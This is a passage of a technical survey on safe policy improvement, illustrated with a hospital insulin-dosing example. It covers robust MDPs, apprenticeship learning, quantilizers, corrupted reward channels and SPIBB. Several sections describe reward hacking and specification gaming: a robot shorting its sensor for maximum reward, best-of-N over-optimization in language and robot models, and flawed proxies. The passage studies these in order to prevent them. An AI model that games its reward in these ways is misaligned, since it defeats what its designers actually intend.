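Here R is the largest absolute reward per step, and e* and e_B are the averages of e, weighted by the discounted time that π* and the baseline, respectively, spend in each state. The shortfall is also never larger than the baseline's. Optimizing within the estimated model and ignoring its errors gives a similar bound, but with the largest e of any state-action pair in place of the two averages, so one rarely observed action can make the bound useless.

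The averages still have to be small for the bound to be informative. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the factor in front is 760 and no two policies' returns can differ by more than 40, so e* + e_B must be below about 0.053. On the grid of 25 squares, that takes about 72,000 observations of each pair that the two policies use. The bound also doesn't show the advantage of the paired comparison, because Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the method that uses the separate test.

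### Finding the worst model

Petrik and colleagues prove that solving their objective exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard.

In an ordinary robust MDP, nature's problem is easy because it only has to lower one policy's return. In the glucose example, it always picks the lowest chance that a raise works. When nature minimizes the difference between two policies' returns, lowering that chance hurts both policies, and whether the difference shrinks depends on how much each policy relies on raises. If the chance lay between 0.7 and 0.9, nature would choose 0.9, the best case for both policies, because the new policy's lead is 1.28 at 0.9 and 1.33 at 0.7. With many states, the right choice in one state depends on the choices in the others, so nature can't choose separately for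 each state even if the set is rectangular. In the proof, nature's choices stand for the truth values of the variables in a logical formula, and the difference can reach its lowest conceivable value only if some assignment makes the formula true.

The problem becomes easy if the hospital knows exactly how patients respond to the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then the same under every model, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of policies, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that this kind of robust MDP has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers involved. Asadi (2026) writes in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* that earlier results had established this only for sets that limit the change in any single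 probability, and proves it for sets that limit the total size of the changes, the kind used in the 2016 paper.

Their approximate algorithm turns every problem into this special case. It sets e to zero for the action that the baseline takes in each state, keeps it for all other actions, and solves the resulting robust MDP. Any departure from the baseline then has to beat it even if the new action's results are as bad as the records allow. Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for this shortcut. The baseline often produced the data, so its own transitions may be well estimated, and errors in the transitions often affect both policies about equally. In the example with +10 and −10, the algorithm finds the better policy.

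However, the shortcut gives up the guarantee, because setting e to zero for the baseline's actions may leave the true model out of the reduced set. A policy that does better than the baseline under every model in that set may then do worse than it in reality.

### Experiments and criticism

The paper's first experiment uses a grid modeled on customers using a website. The 12 columns represent the stage of the visit, and the 3 rows represent conditions such as the customer's satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column, but the chance that an action fails depends on the row. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the rows. Petrik and colleagues built models from up to 3,000 recorded transitions and averaged the improvement over 40 runs.

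With few samples, the approximate algorithm did much better than the alternatives and reliably improved on the baseline. Optimizing within the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The method that applies the separate test to a robust policy was unlikely to change the baseline because the sets were so wide. With 144 state-action pairs, 3,000 transitions give about 21 observations per pair, which makes e about 1.8 at δ = 0.05, where the maximum is 2.

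The data in this experiment came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the first reason for trusting the baseline's transitions didn't apply. The algorithm still worked, but an average over 40 runs doesn't show how often a run did worse than the baseline, and δ is supposed to limit that frequency.

The second experiment involved using a battery to buy and sell electricity. The physics of charging is well understood, so the only uncertainty was how the price moves among 10 levels. The approximate algorithm performed best in most cases, while a robust MDP without a baseline performed about the same as optimizing within the estimated model. This evidence is weaker because the results average only five runs.

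Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their 2019 comparison for three reasons. First, it assumes that the estimated model has no error on the baseline's transitions, which is very restrictive. If the baseline takes every action in every state with some probability, as in all their experiments, this assumption removes the uncertainty, and the algorithm just optimizes within the estimated model. Second, it is so slow that they could have checked its safety only on simple tasks. Third, it can keep a guarantee only by adding a conservative safety test, which failed every time in their experiments.

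The first of these matters most for the hospital, because Petrik and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline, but clinicians treat similar patients differently. Nearly every dose would therefore count as a baseline action and be treated as having no error. The definition of the problem has lasted better than the algorithm. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* still looks for a policy that approximately improves on the baseline in every MDP of such a set.

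### An earlier version for unknown rewards

In 2007, Syed and Schapire at Princeton used almost the same objective for the opposite kind of uncertainty, where the transitions are known and the reward is not. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* studied an apprentice that watches an expert act and must do at least as well without being told what the expert is trying to achieve.

They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it is touching another car. The weights w are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of each feature under policy π, and μ_E the same list for the expert. The return of π is then w · μ(π), and the apprentice solves

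max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The worst-case weights put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. The apprentice therefore maximizes its smallest advantage on any feature. If that advantage is 0 or more, the apprentice is at least as good as the expert under every reward in the class.

The score can't be negative, but the proof is longer than in the 2016 paper because the apprentice chooses among random mixtures of deterministic policies and may not be able to copy the expert directly. If nature had to fix the weights first, the apprentice could respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whoever moves first.

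In each round of the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so its apprentice was guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert but couldn't do much better. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can beat the expert if the designer knows the sign of each feature and can define the features so that more is never worse. It then looks for a policy with more of every feature than the expert's. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the feature list must include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal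 loss on the other, so the guaranteed advantage over the expert is exactly 0. If this is true of every feature, the apprentice can only imitate the expert. For example, a hospital that doesn't know whether more blood samples are good (closer monitoring) or bad (discomfort and cost) has to take as many as its clinicians did.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator whose three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road.

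| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Without an expert, the method becomes plain maximin over the weights. It then drove at medium speed with no collisions, which is safer than what it learned from the fast expert. One possible reward gives all the weight to speed, and under that reward an apprentice that slows down does worse than an expert at top speed. The baseline therefore kept the apprentice at a dangerous speed. For the same reason, the guaranteed advantage over this expert was 0, so the objective didn't require the drop in collisions from 1.1 to 0.5.

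One of the two objectives is much easier to solve, though they look similar. When the transitions are known, a policy's occupancy measure is fixed and its return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the difference from the baseline is linear in the rewards nature chooses. When the transitions are unknown, nature's choice changes both policies' occupancy measures at once, which makes the 2016 problem NP-hard.

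### Probable and improbable rewards

If a change must be an improvement under every reward, one unlikely reward can block it, as R4 blocked a1. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaces the worst case with the average over the worst few percent of cases, weighting each reward by its probability given the expert's behavior. The method applies this average to the difference from the expert's return and combines it with the average over all cases, in proportions the user sets. The resulting problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

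Suppose the hospital gives R4 a probability of 5 percent and divides the rest equally among R1 to R3. The worst 20 percent of cases for a1 then contain all of R4, where a1 loses 1, and another 15 percent of the total probability, where it gains 1. Their average is (0.05 × (−1) + 0.15 × 1) / 0.20 = 0.5, so the hospital adopts a1. It still rejects the aggressive rule a2, which loses 8 under R3, because R3 alone fills the worst 20 percent. This method requires the hospital to assign probabilities to its hypotheses, which Bewley's theory was designed to avoid, and to put R1 to R4 on a common scale.

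Brown and colleagues tried the method on a small grid of white and red cells. The demonstration crossed only white cells on its way to the exit, so it didn't show how bad red cells are. They sampled 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration and optimized for the worst 5 percent. The policy scored against the demonstrator avoided all red cells, while the policy scored on its own return took a shortcut through one, because white cells probably had a cost too. Comparison with the demonstrator made red cells look riskier, since the demonstrator had never entered one. The follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains that a policy scored against the demonstrator imitates where the reward is uncertain and can beat the demonstrator where the evidence about the reward is strong. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not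 guarantee safety.

### Later work on models and treatment rules

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the objective of the 2016 paper to problems too large for a table. It takes the worst case over every model that fits the records nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The resulting policy is provably no worse than the baseline if these models include the true one and the baseline is one of the policies the program can choose. The baseline need not have produced the data.

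In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end a reward of 1. The data contain only moves to the left, and the baseline always goes right. An ordinary offline method would learn to go left. Under the relative objective, the worst case can be a model in which going right gives a high reward, so the agent can avoid a loss relative to the baseline only by copying it where there are no data.

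Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that many baselines cannot be improved. If the baseline is the best policy for any one model in the set, then no policy beats it under that model, so the largest guaranteed gain is 0. This holds even for a baseline chosen for the most optimistic model, so the method can keep a reckless baseline. They conclude that choosing the baseline amounts to choosing the goal of learning.

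Their practical version trains a neural network for the policy against an adversary made up of a network for the model and two more that estimate returns. They tested it on 14 simulated robot datasets with a near-expert baseline that took actions the data didn't contain. It was no worse than the baseline on all 14, by the lenient criterion that the confidence intervals overlapped, and strictly better on 5. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak to find the worst case, and because exact solutions are NP-hard to compute, a user can't easily check this.

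The worst case is much easier to find when there is only one decision per person. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) allows for unrecorded reasons behind past treatment decisions, like a clinician's judgment that a patient looks strong. The records then give only an interval for a treatment's effect on each type of patient. The best rule relative to a baseline changes the baseline's decision only where the whole interval is on one side of zero. For example, a patient keeps the present treatment if the effect of a higher dose lies between −0.1 and 0.3, but gets the higher dose if the effect lies between 0.05 and 0.3.

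*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) studies a scoring rule that advises American judges about people awaiting trial. The existing rule is deterministic, so people with the same risk factors always received the same recommendation, and reweighting the records can't show how a different one would have worked. The method assumes that outcomes vary with the risk factors in a restricted way, for example that the factors' effects are additive. It finds the largest loss relative to the existing rule that is consistent with the data and this assumption, and accepts a new rule only if that loss is below zero. Its conclusions depend on the assumption, which the data can't fully check.

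Other work measures regret against the best policy for each model instead of against a fixed baseline. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this regret is not a special case of comparison with a fixed baseline, because the best policy changes from model to model. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies this kind of regret over a finite list of MDPs. When the uncertainty is continuous, the calculation is at least as hard as in the 2016 problem. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that checking whether a given policy's regret stays within a limit is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Its practical method divides the uncertainty into cells, computes a candidate policy for each and tests each candidate on all the cells.

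### The assumption of a known reward

The 2016 guarantee accounts for errors in the model of how patients respond, but it assumes the reward is known. Petrik and colleagues say that extending the method to estimated rewards is straightforward, which is true if the records contain noisy measurements of the true reward. The worst case can then also be taken over the rewards, within error limits that shrink as data accumulate. Bhardwaj and colleagues include rewards in their models this way. But if the records contain only a proxy, such as glucose readings when the hospital cares about survival, the guarantee covers only the proxy.

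Syed and Schapire's guarantee covers uncertainty about what the designer wants, but only among weighted sums of the listed features. If the true reward differs from every such sum by up to ε_R per step, the shortfall they allow must be at least 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, this minimum is 2. If the list leaves out low glucose, the apprentice can match the clinicians on every listed feature and still cause many more episodes of it. Adding features protects against more omissions, but the new policy then has to match the clinicians on each added feature, and a single feature of unknown sign reduces the guaranteed gain to 0.

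## From 2016: quantilizers and limits on expected cost

Syed and Schapire's apprentice is protected only against mistakes about the features on the designer's list, but a quantilizer gives limited protection against harms that nobody has listed. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and presented it at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the proposal, gives the example of a program whose only objective is to make money on the stock market and which might cause a market crash.

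### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each option's probability before any optimization, and a proxy reward, which scores the options. For the hospital, the base distribution could be how often its clinicians choose each dose. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by proxy reward and samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10 percent. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to options with some probability under the base distribution.

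Let π_b(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and π_q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Above the cutoff, π_q(a) = π_b(a)/q, because the quantilizer drops the other options and scales up the remaining probability, which totals q, to 1. Below the cutoff, π_q(a) is 0. An option that straddles the cutoff keeps only the part above it. Therefore

π_q(a) ≤ π_b(a)/q for every option a

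Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over the options:

sum over a of π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of π_b(a) c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. The proof requires only that c is never negative, so the bound holds for every such cost, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose the base distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a harmful option with a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost is 0.1, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 10. The expected cost reaches that bound if the harmful option scores in the top 1 percent, because the quantilizer then has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. If the option scores below the cutoff, the quantilizer never chooses it. A maximizer would always choose the option if it had the highest score, at a cost of 1,000.

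One objection to satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that is good enough, is that a satisficer might build a maximizer. MIRI points out that this can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer might build one too, but the same cap limits the probability of this to at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution.

### Why it is the best choice when the cost is unknown

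Suppose the true reward of an option a is U(a) − c(a), where U is the proxy and c is a hidden cost. The hospital doesn't know c but believes that c averages at most k under the base distribution, because its clinicians rarely cause harms that the proxy misses.

For any policy, let r be its largest density ratio. In the worst case, the whole hidden cost falls on the option with that ratio, so the expected cost is k × r. The guaranteed true reward is therefore the policy's average proxy reward minus k × r. For a given r, the policy with the highest proxy reward makes the best-scoring options r times as likely as under the baseline and drops the rest. That policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/r, so no policy has a higher guaranteed true reward than the quantilizer with the best q.

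This maximin choice still allows the agent to act, because the uncertainty set contains only costs that are small on average under the base distribution. The same set explains why the policy is random. A policy that always takes one option with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 has a density ratio of 10,000, so its expected cost could be up to 10,000 times that of the base distribution.

If the proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. With k = 0.005, the guarantee depends on q as follows.

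| q | Average proxy reward | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

The best value is q = √(2k) = 0.1. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.045 to the proxy reward but eliminates the guaranteed gain over the base distribution. The hospital can't measure k, however, because k includes harms it doesn't know about. A later section covers what a known correlation between proxy and true reward would justify.

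### Comparison with safe policy improvement

| | Quantilizer | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | Multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q | Allows a return at most ζ below the baseline's |
| What it covers | Every non-negative cost, specified or not | Only the reward that the program measures |
| What it needs | A base distribution and a score for each option | Data on outcomes or a set of plausible models |
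| Loss relative to the baseline | Possible, and large if q is small | More than ζ with probability at most δ |

Suppose the clinicians in the first dosing example follow the present rule b for 60 percent of patients, the cautious revision a1 for 39 percent and the aggressive rule a2 for 1 percent. If the hospital uses R1 as its proxy, the top 10 percent consists of all the a2 decisions and some of the a1 decisions, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses a2 with probability 0.1 and a1 with probability 0.9.

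| Policy | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.46 | −1.69 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 6.6 | −1.9 |
| Always a2 | 12 | −10 |
| Always a1 | 6 | −1 |

An SPI method that measured only R1 would accept a2 for everyone and lose 8.31 under R3. The quantilizer loses only 0.21 under R3 without using R3, but it still does worse than the clinicians. If the hospital had listed R3, it could have used the baseline-relative rule and chosen a1 for everyone, which is better than the clinicians' mixture under R1, R2 and R3. The hospital can combine the two protections by testing a policy on the rewards it can name and capping the policy's density ratio to limit losses under those it can't.

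A quantilizer is guaranteed to do at least as well as its base distribution only if it raises the proxy reward by at least (1/q − 1) times the base distribution's hidden cost. If that cost is 0.1 and q = 0.01, the proxy reward must rise by at least 9.9.

### Many decisions in a row

The cap applies to whatever the quantilizer samples. If it samples each of T decisions separately, each decision can become up to 1/q times as likely, and a sequence of decisions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

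In the earlier glucose example, the clinicians raise the dose in a quarter of the hours with high glucose. If raising it scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer that treats each hour separately with q = 1/4 raises it every time. For a patient whose glucose stays high for ten hours, the clinicians would raise the dose ten times in a row with a probability of about one in a million, while the quantilizer would always do so. If the accumulated insulin makes only this sequence dangerous, the quantilizer's expected cost is about a million times the clinicians'. A quantilizer that sampled whole ten-hour sequences with q = 1/4 could increase the expected cost at most fourfold, but it would have much less freedom in each hour. If the factor of 4 were spread evenly over the ten decisions, each could become only about 1.15 times as likely.

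The factor stays at 1/q for several decisions if they don't affect each other and their costs add up to the total cost, because the bound then applies to each cost. Taylor warned that this assumption can fail badly. In Taylor's example, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and both choices are equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros and later runs the file as software. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely, but the whole sequence could form a dangerous program.

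Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for MDPs in 2018, one of the posts on LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an online forum's index page for the subject. In this version the hidden cost is a penalty attached to each state, and its average over the baseline's occupancy measure is at most k. The best guarantee comes from the policy that maximizes

(average reward) − k × (largest ratio of the policy's share of time in a state to the baseline's)

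In the glucose example, the average reward is the share of discounted time in range. The baseline gets 0.5 − k. A policy that always raises the dose at high glucose spends 0.8 of its time in range, 1.6 times the baseline's share, so it gets 0.8 − 1.6k. The hospital should switch if k is below 0.5. The policy makes a raise four times as likely in each hour of high glucose, but the factor is only 1.6 because the hidden penalty depends on time spent in states, not on particular sequences. The danger of ten raises in a row would count only if the state included recent doses.

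Kosoy showed that if the discount factor is constant, the best policy can be the same at every step, as in ordinary optimization. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. Linear programming finds its value in polynomial time, whereas optimizing the 2016 objective of Petrik and colleagues is NP-hard. As in Syed and Schapire's problem, the transitions are known and only the reward is uncertain.

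### Corrupted rewards

A reward signal can also be wrong in particular places. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. They prove that without assumptions about where such errors occur, every agent's worst-case regret in true reward is at least half of the largest possible. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and different errors produce the same observations, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other.

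They then assume that at most m of the |S| states are corrupt. Their simplest quantilizer visits every state, samples one at random from those with an observed reward of at least θ, and stays there. In the worst case, all m corrupt states are in that group and have a true reward of 0. If at least a fraction 1 − θ of all states have a reward of θ or more, setting θ to 1 − √(m/|S|) limits the regret per step to

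1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))²

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, θ is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Corrupt states make up at most about 3 percent of the states the agent samples from. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a regret close to 1.

The conditions are demanding because the agent must be able to reach every state and stay there, and high rewards must be common. If the agent can't stay in one place, sampling from the best-scoring policies may not help, because they may all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from different states. They say this agent is unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is weak if it spends most of its time traveling between good states.

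They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, θ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, θ = 0.8 |
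|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that picked evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one would average 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72, so most of the quantilizer's results are near what the theory suggests. With one goal tile, however, the agent with θ = 0.8 almost always ended up on the corrupt tile. The standard deviations between runs were also large, from 0.18 to 0.45. Each run tends to settle on one tile, which is either good or worthless, so even with four goal tiles about a fifth of the runs should end on the corrupt one. A good average over many runs therefore gives little assurance to a hospital that makes a choice only once.

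### When the guarantee applies

The quantilizer's bound treats the hidden part of the reward as a pure cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also allows options to be better than the proxy indicates. There, the true reward is U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy and I is the hidden part, and the average of I under human demonstrations is at least −k. The best strategy depends on the limits on I.

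If I is at most M, quantilizing has the best guarantee:

(average proxy reward) − k/q − (1/q − 1)M

With k = 0.1, q = 0.1 and M = 0, the deduction is 1. With M = 1 it is 10, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask much larger hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer can drop the benefits and keep the harms.

If I has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between. If the worst possible hidden loss is small, the hospital might as well optimize. If I has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

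Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a car had to reach a goal on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball program could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations, respectively, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction.

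Optimizing the proxy produced high proxy scores but poor true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, where the hidden part is never positive. Sample size may partly explain the mixed results, because 1 percent of 380 demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 for 3,835 demonstrations. Carey also notes that the trained programs only approximate the quantilizer's distribution, so the theoretical bound need not hold for them.

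### Objections

A safe base distribution may contain little that is useful. If clinicians would come up with a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably, and any harm may become a trillion times more likely. An accurate model of a single clinician may predict one dose with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from. Quantilizing each small step of a large task can produce unusual results, but the factors by which harm may become more likely multiply across the steps. Quantilizers suit tasks where the top few percent of ordinary performance is good enough.

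In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) argues that quantilizing adds little to the model it samples from. A natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human behavior, draw about 1/q samples and keep the best. Drawing 1,000 samples gives about 10 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the set of options ten times, but takes 1,000 times the computation. Jermyn suspects that a larger model would be a better use of those resources. Jermyn also argues that power and danger rise together, because unlikely samples include imitations of people or machines that nobody would want to consult. One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid the repeated sampling. This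 would reduce the computation, but the second model would satisfy the bound only as far as it copied the selected distribution accurately.

Keeping the best of N samples, which developers of language models call best-of-N, differs slightly from quantilizing but has the same kind of bound. An option can win only if it is among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its base probability, so the expected cost is at most N times its base value. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer therefore share a cap of 100 times, but when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the quantilizer averages slightly higher, at 0.995 compared with 0.990.

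*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that quantilizers will lose too much performance to be a worthwhile protection, because they restrict the system's planning everywhere. The loss depends on the task. In the example with evenly spread scores, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 5 percent of the best score, but in the example of the cure it loses almost all of it.

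A 2023 post on LessWrong asked why a quantilizer doesn't also cut off the top of the distribution, where the most extreme options are. Without further assumptions, doing so weakens the guarantee. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles uses only 9 percent of the base distribution, so the cap rises from 10 to about 11.1, and the average proxy reward falls. Always taking the option at the 99th percentile is worse still, since the whole hidden cost might fall on that one option. Cutting off the top can help if the designer knows that the proxy's errors are concentrated there. In the example where the harm costs 1,000, if the harmful option is the highest-scoring one, leaving out the top 0.01 percent removes the harm.

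### Recent tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from best-of-N and other relatives of the quantilizer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection on the proxy gets stronger. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the best selection strength, and stopping there reduced reward hacking in its experiments.

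*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes nearly the same assumption as Taylor, that the reward model is accurate only on typical samples from the language model. It subtracts a penalty from the score of atypical responses instead of limiting the density ratio. This can beat a quantilizer if the penalty identifies the unreliable responses, since a quantilizer treats all options in the top fraction alike. But the guarantee depends on the penalty being large enough wherever the reward model is wrong, a condition the quantilizer's bound doesn't require.

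*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that turn images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate movements, N, grew, the selected movements were increasingly ones whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then tried softer selection among 75 candidates, in which a higher score made a candidate more likely to be chosen but did not guarantee it. They ran this on 60 cases, with ten repetitions each. None of the four degrees of softness they tried was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. They call the remedy modest.

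Some training methods approximate a quantilizer without sampling many times for each answer. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards a language model's response according to its rank among the responses a reference model would give. A parameter β sets how strongly training departs from the reference model. At β = 0.1, only the top 23 percent of responses become more likely, and at β = 0.001, only the top 1 percent do. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to e^(rank/β), with the rank between 0 and 1. For small β, the largest factor is about 1/β, so β corresponds to a quantilizer's q. The trained network only approximates this policy, so training aims for this cap but doesn't guarantee it.

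*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about a different kind of limit, a KL penalty that holds an agent near a starting policy. That policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and is nearly useless but harmless. Under the paper's assumptions, a very capable agent that maximizes a proxy without restraint ends up worse than the starting policy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. With the penalty, the agent can do better than the starting policy even if the proxy contains very little information, provided only that some of the possible starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward still has to find them.

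## From 2017: falling back on the baseline where data are scarce

A quantilizer limits every option by the same factor, 1/q, however much the hospital knows about it. But a hospital with thousands of records of small dose increases and only three of large ones has reason to treat the two differently. Laroche and colleagues built an offline method on this distinction, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which they first circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. "Bootstrapping" here means using the baseline's choices where data are scarce, not the resampling technique that Thomas and colleagues used in their tests.

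### How the method works

Petrik and colleagues maximized the worst-case difference from the baseline, which is NP-hard. Laroche and colleagues keep the set Ξ of plausible models but look for the policy with the highest return in the estimated model M̂, on condition that it loses at most ζ under any plausible model:

max over π of ρ(π, M̂), such that ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ

This is still too hard to solve exactly, so SPIBB replaces the condition with a rule about counts:

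1. The program counts how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset and estimates a model from the records.
2. It marks a pair as rare if its count is below a threshold, N_min.
3. For rare pairs, the new policy copies the baseline's probability.
4. In each state, the rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that are not rare.
5. The program recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats step 4 until the policy stops changing.

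This procedure converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that obey the copying rule, and it takes about as long as ordinary planning.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with four actions in one state. The table uses their numbers but replaces their abstract actions with changes in insulin dose. Stopping the insulin and raising the dose a lot are both rare in the records.

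| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Greedy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Rare | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hold | Common | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small raise | Common | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Large raise | Rare | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A greedy update gives every patient the large raise because of a high estimate that may come from two or three lucky cases. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for the two rare actions and moves the 0.4 probability of holding to the small raise, which has the highest estimated value among the common actions.

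The last column shows a variant in which the baseline's probability is only an upper limit for rare actions, so the program can drop a rare action that looks bad. Here it takes the 0.1 away from stopping. The variant has no guarantee. If stopping looks bad only because two patients happened to do poorly, the new policy drops a useful action on very little evidence.

### The guarantee

For the version that copies the baseline exactly, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

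ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √(2/N_min × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (estimated gain)

V is the largest absolute value a return can have, and the estimated gain is how much the new policy outperforms the baseline in the estimated model.

The proof treats a common action, together with any rare actions that the baseline takes before the next common one, as a single composite action. Because the baseline collected the data, the records contain at least N_min examples of each composite action, including what happened during the rare actions. The estimated model therefore predicts the results of composite actions fairly accurately, even if it is badly wrong about individual rare actions. The baseline and every policy that obeys the copying rule consist of composite actions. The model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most half of the first term in ζ, so its estimate of the difference in return between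 such a policy and the baseline is off by at most the whole term.

In every SPIBB experiment, some state-action pair was so rare in the data that the earlier bound for optimizing in the estimated model was useless. SPIBB's bound uses N_min, a count threshold that the user sets. A high threshold makes the bound's first term small but leaves few pairs to optimize, and if every pair falls below it, the algorithm returns the baseline.

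### The threshold in theory and in practice

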